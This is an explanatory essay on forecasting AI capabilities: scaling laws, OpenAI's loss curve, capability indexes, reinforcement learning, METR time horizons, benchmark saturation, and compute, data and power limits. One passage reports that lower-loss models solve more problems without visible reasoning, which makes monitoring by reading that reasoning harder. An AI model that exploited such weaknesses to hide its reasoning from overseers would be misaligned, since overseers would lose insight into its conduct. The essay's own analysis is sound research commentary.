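The probability of the right option rises with each larger model, but the medium model still gets the question wrong. It has learned enough to give a popular misconception a high probability, but not enough to rule it out. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, a researcher would also have to predict the probability it gives the misconception, and average loss contains almost no information about that. Schaeffer and colleagues think it might be possible to find scaling laws for the probabilities of wrong options.

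Their result also weakens Du's check a little. Testers calculate the Brier score after the third step, and Schaeffer's group found that it was no easier to predict than the rescaled probabilities it comes from. A score can be smooth and still have lost most of its connection with compute. In Du's models, the raw probability of the right answer could have been rising during the flat stretch while the probabilities of the wrong options rose too. The threshold would then be partly a product of the test format, though this seems less likely for the maths problems, which have no answer options.

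Scores averaged over a whole benchmark change much more smoothly than scores on single questions, partly because a model may start repeating one misconception as it stops repeating another.

### How often the tidy curve appears

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how many tasks improve predictably. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that the average error across many tasks follows loss closely. Taken one at a time, only 18 of the 46, or 39%, followed a simple curve of the form

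$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ is the loss on a chosen text, and researchers fit the other letters.

The other 28 were irregular in five ways. On some tasks, models got worse as their loss fell. On others, the score changed direction partway, improved with so much scatter that the curve was of little use, or showed no trend at all. The last group had "breakthrough" curves, which stay flat and then rise sharply. A breakthrough curve may be quite orderly when seen in full, but the rise is very hard to predict from the flat part.

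The text used to measure loss also mattered, which makes it harder to infer abilities from OpenAI's graph. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. They tested the models on HellaSwag, a task in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a description. When they measured loss on C4, which is web text, both sets of models followed the same curve. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, the models trained on RedPajama looked better with loss measured on web text, while those trained on C4 looked better with loss measured on code.

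The models and their scores were the same throughout. RedPajama contains program code, and models trained on code probably predict it well without being any better at everyday reasoning. This lowers their loss, which makes their scores look poor for that loss. The same effect could distort OpenAI's curve if the company now trains on more code than it used to, although Ivanov's open models showed little sign of it.

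Even the details of a test can change the shape of the curve. Lourie's group compared ten tasks that two research projects both used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the models more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

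That last case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look more regular with a wider range of models. All the data also come from two projects, which may share biases, and the researchers say that better methods may overcome the problem. The 39% figure is still good evidence against assuming, without checking, that a task will improve smoothly, but these limits mean it is not the share of all abilities that could be predicted.

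### Forecasts that come within a few points

Krajewski's group, at Apple, are more optimistic. They skip loss altogether and relate accuracy directly to training compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

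Suppose a benchmark has an $\alpha$ of 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. If a model scores 0.8%, successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to about 9%, 30%, 55%, 74% and 86%. A single power law with no break in it produces these scores, even though they look like an ability that appears, takes off and levels out. The 30-token answer would follow the same curve if the loss on its tokens fell towards zero as a power law. Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why the formula works.

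They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and trained on 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. To test the formula's forecasts, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (maths word problems). The more flexible formula, which allows one bend, was off by 2.5 points on average.

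A separate comparison tested the older approach, which forecasts a measure like loss and then converts it into a benchmark score. The two versions of this approach were wrong by 4.4 and 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for forecasting the score directly. They often fitted the known runs well, but small errors in the first stage grew in the second. Direct forecasts may therefore be more accurate than forecasts that go through loss.

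These forecasts are good, and they are compatible with Lourie's results because Krajewski's group worked under much easier conditions. The group kept the recipe and data mixture fixed and chose popular benchmarks. It also left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing, because such results were too noisy.

Krajewski's rule would remove the flat stretches in Du's experiment, so the method can forecast how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. When the group trained models only on C4, the models performed at chance on code and maths, so there was no curve to extend.

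The formula also can't show whether capabilities have a ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues assume that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute, except in a variant that allows for faulty questions. A good fit over a short range doesn't test that assumption. Their largest run used about a fiftieth as much compute as the largest K2 model, and they tested models before any post-training.

It is unclear how far ahead these forecasts can reach. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast covered a much greater range of compute, but it was for one set of problems, and a company is more likely to publicise a forecast that came true. Changes in the training recipe and sharp bends in the trend can make these forecasts wrong, just as they can with forecasts of loss.

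A developer can therefore be reasonably confident in a forecast of the average score on an existing test for a somewhat larger model built in the same way, provided that smaller models already do better than chance. But the developer would be unwise to put much trust in a forecast of whether a model with 100 times the compute will be able to do a specific task that no model can do today.

### Abilities on OpenAI's curve

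Pachocki's graph of OpenAI's losses puts a short description of an ability next to some of the models. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists them:

| Loss | Model | Description on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.913 | GPT-4 | Does better when it thinks before answering |
| 0.871 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | A useful programmer |
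| 0.828 | GPT-5.6 Sol | A cybersecurity expert |
| 0.761 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |

The models without descriptions on the graph make it hard to believe that each ability appears at a particular level of loss. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had a loss of 0.876. GPT-5.3-Codex came out a year later with almost the same loss, 0.871, but only the later model is labeled "a useful programmer". GPT-5.2 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5, even though it came out ten months later. GPT-4o and o1 share a single point at 0.904, although OpenAI trained only o1 to reason at length before answering. Most of these differences probably come from post-training.

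The mathematical result also required more than a low loss. The Millennium Prize problem on the graph is unnamed, but 日本時事新聞 points to OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, announced in September. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and an internal model considerably stronger than GPT-6 Astra. A single agent with the same base model might well have made no progress.

Pachocki's more specific observation comes from an internal OpenAI evaluation in which models attempt unsolved problems in mathematics. He says groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another when the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This sounds like Du's threshold at a much higher level of difficulty. But the scoring rule could also explain the jump. A long proof fails if one step is wrong, so a modest improvement in the reliability of each step could turn almost no successes into many. Without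 OpenAI's results for earlier models, including near misses, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss on the graph (quoted by Mowshowitz). His objection seems right about the descriptions, which OpenAI added once it knew what each model could do. If GPT-5.6 Sol had turned out to be an expert in chemistry, OpenAI would have labeled it that way, and the graph would have looked just as convincing.

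Loss figures still have some value despite this objection, and they may be useful in the way Moore's law was. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People couldn't use it to predict smartphones, but they could use it to predict that computers would keep getting better and that plans based on the machines of the day would soon be out of date.

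At least one ability seems to follow loss fairly closely. 日本時事新聞 describes an OpenAI research report of 10 November, which found that models with lower loss could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Even here, OpenAI found the relationship by measuring models it had already trained, but it can now use it to predict something about the next one. It expects that monitoring models by reading their written reasoning will become harder.

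Pachocki also forecasts further transformative capabilities once loss enters the range from 0.68 to 0.70. The probability of the right token rises only slightly, from about 47% at a loss of 0.76 to about 50% at 0.69, and nothing about that change suggests a new kind of ability. He bases the forecast on what happened at earlier points on the curve, which makes it reasonable to expect new abilities but doesn't show what they will be. Pachocki acknowledges that he doesn't know, and thinks OpenAI may not even be testing for them yet. Larsen and colleagues report that he also lists the metric's detachment from "actionable evaluations" among four weaknesses of his own proposal.

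The forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because almost any impressive result from a model at 0.69 could count as a success. Before training the model, OpenAI could make the forecast much more informative by publishing a list of tasks its models can't yet do and the score it expects on each at 0.70. Wrong predictions would be as useful as correct ones, since they would show which kinds of tasks can't be forecast from loss.

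There may not be much time to do it. The graph's last point is an unnamed internal model with a loss of 0.732, which is 0.032 above the top of the range. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by more than that in the two months between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

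## Why tests show only part of what a model can do

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 eleven months later, with almost the same pretraining loss. On an index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Kaplan objects that a limit based on loss would miss gains of this kind, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures for these and two other OpenAI models:

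| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI put far more compute into pretraining GPT-4.5 than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored ten points higher on the index, but finished well behind both reasoning models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

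### What the index measures

Anthropic calculated these scores with its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from exam statistics. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $d$ and a steepness $k$. In the basic version of the method, the expected score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-d)}}$$

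A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. A fitting program chooses all the values together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so the index can compare GPT-4 with recent models that would get nearly full marks on the tests of 2023. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better estimates of uncertainty.

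The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Epoch's public version, GPT-4o scores about 129 and o3 about 147, a gap of 18 points instead of 22. The two versions differ more on newer models. Claude Fable 5 scores 162 on Epoch's version and 170 on Anthropic's, so it would be a mistake to compare scores across the two versions.

The 18-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is much too large to be noise. Epoch's 90% intervals run from 124 to 131 for GPT-4o and 145 to 149 for o3. The best models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, and at that pace the same gain would have taken three years.

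A single overall score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores for GPT-6 Astra of 166 overall, 170 for maths and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but three points higher on software.

### How a model improves after pretraining

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, say eight, to the same maths problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one. If two are right, training makes the tokens in those two answers more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem because there is no right answer to reinforce.

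Models trained this way tend to write more before they answer, because checking a step or trying a second approach leads to more right answers. The extra length helps because a network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing more gives it more calculation in total. It can also build on the steps it has already written.

Tools can also increase what a model can do. Suppose a model writes a working program 60% of the time. If it can run the program, see that it fails and try again, the same model will succeed within three attempts about 94% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for leaving Claude Code and Codex, programs that give a model such tools, out of its tests. By December 2025, programmers found AI far more useful than they had in April.

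The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore has several causes. OpenAI trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning, and o3 also does more computation for each answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. That seems fair, but nobody has published a breakdown.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model can learn from reinforcement learning only if some of its attempts succeed, so the training may teach it nothing new and only make it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Whether this is true matters for the method ceiling, because if it is, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

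Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by letting models try each problem many times. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on one try, its chance of solving it at least once in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

They found that the trained models did better with one try, but that base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try, while the trained model has a 90% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30.

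| Tries per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 63 |
| 10 | 18 | 70 |
| 100 | 87 | 70 |
| 256 | 99 | 70 |

Yue's group concluded that reinforcement learning made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

Wen and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that some of the base models' successes were luck. One of the usual tests, a competition called AIME, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would hit the right number at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. When Wen's group gave credit only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, the base model's advantage disappeared. But they relied on another language model to judge the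 reasoning. Yue's group had also checked some solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found that the base models had usually reasoned correctly at least once.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more varied tasks. It could then solve some logic puzzles that it had previously failed on every attempt. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but it comes from one small model.

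Part of the dispute is about what "can't solve it" means. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so the phrase means only that the model didn't solve the problem in the number of tries it was given. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two, the ability is new for anyone who wants the proof, even if the base model could have produced it given enough tries. All three experiments also used far less reinforcement learning than frontier developers use now, so they can't show where the method's limit is.

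### A one-off gain?

Even if reinforcement learning adds abilities, it may not be able to keep adding them as quickly. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. It can double that share five times, to 32%, leaving about two thirds for pretraining. A sixth doubling would bring the share to 64%, and a seventh would exceed 100%. Once the share can't rise any further, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) thinks the share is already very high and may be impossible to double again.

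On this view, OpenAI had a burst of progress when it first scaled up the method, Anthropic had its own burst later, and both bursts will fade. The timing fits OpenAI fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024. AI tools were then too weak to have sped up research much, so something else must have caused the acceleration. Reasoning models appeared that same year.

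Anthropic's case is less clear. METR estimated in November that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's view that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with Anthropic's largest models, plus a smaller lasting speed-up of about 1.6 times, also fit the data quite well. Outsiders can't say much more than this because METR had to redact most of the evidence. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in the report only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

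Epoch's index rose in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, from September 2024 until at least the middle of 2026. If the gains were one-off, progress should have slowed by now, so the argument explains how the acceleration began better than why it lasted. Another cause may have sustained it as the early gains from reinforcement learning ran out. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is an obvious candidate.

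METR's research note of 5 December suggests that the capability indexes show no bend matching the one in OpenAI's loss curve because models also differ in how well they use extra output. For example, two models with the same loss might both solve 40% of problems when limited to 1,000 tokens. If one gains 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length and the other gains 15, they would score 44% and 70% at 100,000 tokens. That large gap would show up in the indexes because, as Techkoll reports, both Epoch's index and METR's own let models use output flexibly.

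METR says its notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, but this idea should be testable. If someone reran the benchmarks with a short, fixed limit on output, OpenAI's scores should show the same bend as its loss.

### When a test runs out

In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

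The index formula shows how benchmark saturation makes differences between models harder to measure. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model 10 points stronger scores 73%. Models 40 and 50 points above the difficulty score 98.2% and 99.3%. These two also differ by 10 points in capability, but on a 50-question test their scores differ by only about half a question, so a faulty answer key would affect the results more than the difference in capability.

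AI agents still have room to improve on the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025). It tests them on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

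GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem on one of the hardest maths tests but failed about four in five freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Someone who saw only the maths result might think AI had run out of things to learn, while the freelance result alone might suggest it was barely useful. Models will probably come to complete nearly all of the freelance projects too, and at this rate it may not take long.

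### How METR measures in hours

METR's time horizon can show progress for longer than an ordinary percentage score, because researchers can keep adding longer tasks. They collect software tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

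$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. For any other success rate $p$, METR (2026) gives the horizon as

$$h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

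A horizon of 27 hours sounds as if you could give the model a three-day job and go home. You could, if you didn't mind a coin toss. The horizons at higher success rates depend on $\beta$, and the two values here are only illustrations:

| Success rate needed | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 98% | 33 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

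METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. It adds that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over. A model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

### How solid the hours are

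Long tasks are expensive to make and to test on people, so METR has never had many of them. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of late 2025. One or two extra successes in that range could change a model's estimated time horizon a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the older set of tasks was nearly saturated by March 2026. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to over a year of progress at a rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

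The new tasks are longer, but the times humans need to do them are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. If that applies to the 27-hour horizon, the true figure could be 12 or 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

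The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these checks, because an error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't affect how fast the horizons grow. But the growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

Difficulty for AI may also not rise steadily with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons in earlier years may have come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. Fithian found a nearly straight-line relation between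 task length and difficulty outside that range, so this can't explain the recent growth.

The rate of growth has itself changed. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the long-run doubling time at about 210 days, or seven months, and the rate for 2025 at 135 days. Starting from 27 hours, the old rate and the newest one lead to quite different places:

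| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| After one year | 272 hours, about 7 working weeks | 89 hours, about 2 working weeks |
| After two years | 2,740 hours, well over a working year | 290 hours, about 7 working weeks |

The two trends' predictions differ by a factor of three after one year and by more than nine after two. The slower trend takes two years to reach roughly the level the faster one reaches in one. The fitted curves don't show which rate will hold, or whether either will.

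### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. A high score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does work where success is a matter of opinion. METR added a few such tasks in November. In one, models had to design new AI tests that METR's researchers could use, but the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

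Models are also improving at this. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has too few tasks to fit a trend, so nobody knows how fast the gap is closing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do and had people grade the results. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use models to grade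 such work.

Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one research group, and its employee standard is high. Two Claude models did reach contractor level when analysing a data centre. The 17-point gap between two models with nearly the same benchmark scores may be the more useful result.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI to calculate how long a task models can complete with an 80% success rate. He calculated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

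These ratios are less reliable than they look, though the direction of the gap is well supported. Naam, an author and investor, converted index scores into horizons himself, so the longer figures aren't METR's measurements of those models. Some of the tasks that employees give a model may also be impossible, or so vague that a new colleague would fail them too. But vague requests are a large part of real work, and OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original ones.

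### Right once and right every time

Easy tasks have a related problem. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models' scores dropped from around 97% to around 86% when they had to be right every time. Independent mistakes could explain a drop of that size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. To find weak spots, they started from questions that some model had already got wrong, so a random sample of easy questions would probably give higher scores. This is a reasonable way to look for the worst case, because an average over random questions would mostly reflect questions that models never miss.

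Small rates of failure matter more as people give agents longer jobs. An agent that handles each step correctly 97% of the time, and can't notice or repair its mistakes, has less than a 5% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Real agents catch some of their own errors, which is why they can finish long tasks. How often they catch them depends on the tools and the task, and a single-try score on short questions doesn't measure it.

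### Why a score is neither a ceiling nor a floor

A good score does not guarantee that a model will do as well elsewhere, because it holds only for the conditions of the test. The questions may resemble the training data, a program may be able to check the answers, and one success may be enough for full marks. If any of these conditions changes, the same model can do worse, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch's work.

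A low score doesn't establish the most a model can do, because a small test can easily miss a rare success. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain kind of proof on each attempt, it will probably solve none of the problems in a test of 100. If it makes 10,000 independent attempts at one problem, about as many as the number of agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, and a proof checker can pick out the attempt that worked. Extra attempts help much less when there is no way to recognise a success.

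Test results also depend on the settings used. Anthropic's comparison used the best internal settings for Claude models and the public settings for OpenAI's, so it may understate what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. Public scores lag behind those of companies' internal models. On Anthropic's index, its best released model scores 179.4, and an internal model from November scores 186.3.

A developer that wants to use tests to decide when to slow down would need to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This is hard because the developer would have to test the model with more attempts, longer reasoning and better tools than anyone will later use, and people often invent the better tools after the model is released.

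## Limits proposed from data, power and mathematics

Because test scores can't show where a capability ceiling lies, some researchers estimate the text, chips and electricity that future training runs would need and when supplies will fall short. Others try to prove that a language model must stop improving at some point, no matter how much its developers spend.

The best-known estimate of supplies is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024. The compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI asked whether that could continue until 2030. It would mean a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or 10,000 times GPT-4's. The researchers estimated the largest run that each input would allow:

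| Input | Largest run by 2030, in operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Electricity across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million times |

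They concluded that the run was probably possible, and that electricity would run short first, then chips. The ranges are very wide, especially for data, where the top is more than 3,000 times the bottom.

Epoch AI's researchers reached much the same conclusion in a later study, *AI in 2030*. They expect growth to continue to 2030 unless investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, chips or energy run short, or AI takes over much of the research. The last could instead speed growth up.

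### Text

Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many as the K2 team used. Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words of unique text, and a lot of that is junk. In a separate 2024 estimate, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

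Developers who run out of new text can still train larger models on the text they have, which shrinks the size term in the scaling law but leaves the data term fixed. An infinitely large model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a loss 0.036 above the floor by Hoffmann's values, or 0.011 by Besiroglu's refit. Chinchilla's data term was 0.163 or 0.075 respectively, so on either fit most of the gain from extra text would come before the text ran out. But both fits are based on much smaller runs, and a small difference in average loss can reflect a lot of missing rare knowledge.

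Developers can also extend the supply of training data. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on the same text about four times gives almost the same benefit as using fresh text. Epoch AI thought images, video and audio might triple the available data.

Synthetic data, which means training text written by a model, is potentially unlimited, but rare knowledge disappears over several generations of models trained only on it. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and a model writes 10,000 new documents with the same frequencies. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, and a second model trained only on those documents could never learn it. Mixing in human text prevents much of this loss. According to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), purely synthetic text can't yet replace real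 text in pretraining, but a mixture can make training five to ten times as fast. The summary also describes a shortage of data as not imminent.

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to mark the answers, which the model writes itself. This is also a reply to the worry that a model trained on human writing can't become better than the writers. A proof checker will accept a correct proof even if no one has written one like it. The reply is much weaker for subjects without a checker, where models still learn mainly from human examples.

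### Chips and electricity

Epoch based its estimate of the electricity needed for a 2030 training run on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run, at 2 × 10²⁹ operations, would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, simpler number formats by two and longer runs by three, for a combined factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or between 5 and 6 gigawatts. In later work with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch forecast 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030.

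In November 2026 the world's largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch's September ranking put its computing equipment at an estimated 946 megawatts. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so electricity hasn't yet become the obstacle that the 2024 study expected. If that growth continues, the record will reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028.

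The growth in computing power may not continue. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as the usual time for a very large data centre, and four to five years for Meta's Hyperion. A company that has to order a data centre four years ahead must guess how much computing it will want before it has seen the next two or three generations of models.

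Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute was in 2024. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expects their computing capacity to grow about fourfold that year. But a company with a tenth of the world's AI computing power, growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5 times, would own all of it within five years. Its growth would have to slow to the pace of chip production long before then. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, so an accident or a war there could slow growth much sooner.

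If training compute grows 2.5 times a year, the hundredfold increase that roughly halves the loss above the floor takes five years, compared with a little over three if compute grows fourfold a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts a sharper slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Scaling that took six years would then take 20 to 25.

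Shortages like these delay progress, but they do not limit how capable models can become. Better methods also shorten the delay, because they get more out of the same chips.

### How long a run can take

A developer with too few chips could run them for longer, but only up to a point. Starting a run early means using older chips and methods. Suppose the computing power available to a new run, counting improvements in both, grows by a factor $g$ each year, and a run keeps whatever it started with. For a fixed finishing date, the most productive length in years is

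$$T = \frac{1}{\ln g}$$

If $g$ is 4, the best length is just under nine months. If methods also improve threefold a year, $g$ is 12 and the best length drops to about five months. A longer run ending on the same date would produce a worse model. Epoch AI assumed runs of two to nine months and thought they were unlikely to exceed a year. Developers can ease this limit by adding chips or changing the data partway through a run, as the K2 team did with its data.

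Signals also take time to pass through the network, and each training step has to finish before the next can start. At K2's 34 million tokens per step, 800 trillion tokens would take about 24 million steps, so a nine-month run would have about one second per step. Developers can put more tokens into each step, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens improve each adjustment to the model less and less. Even Epoch's lowest estimate of this limit is 15 times the size of the 2030 run.

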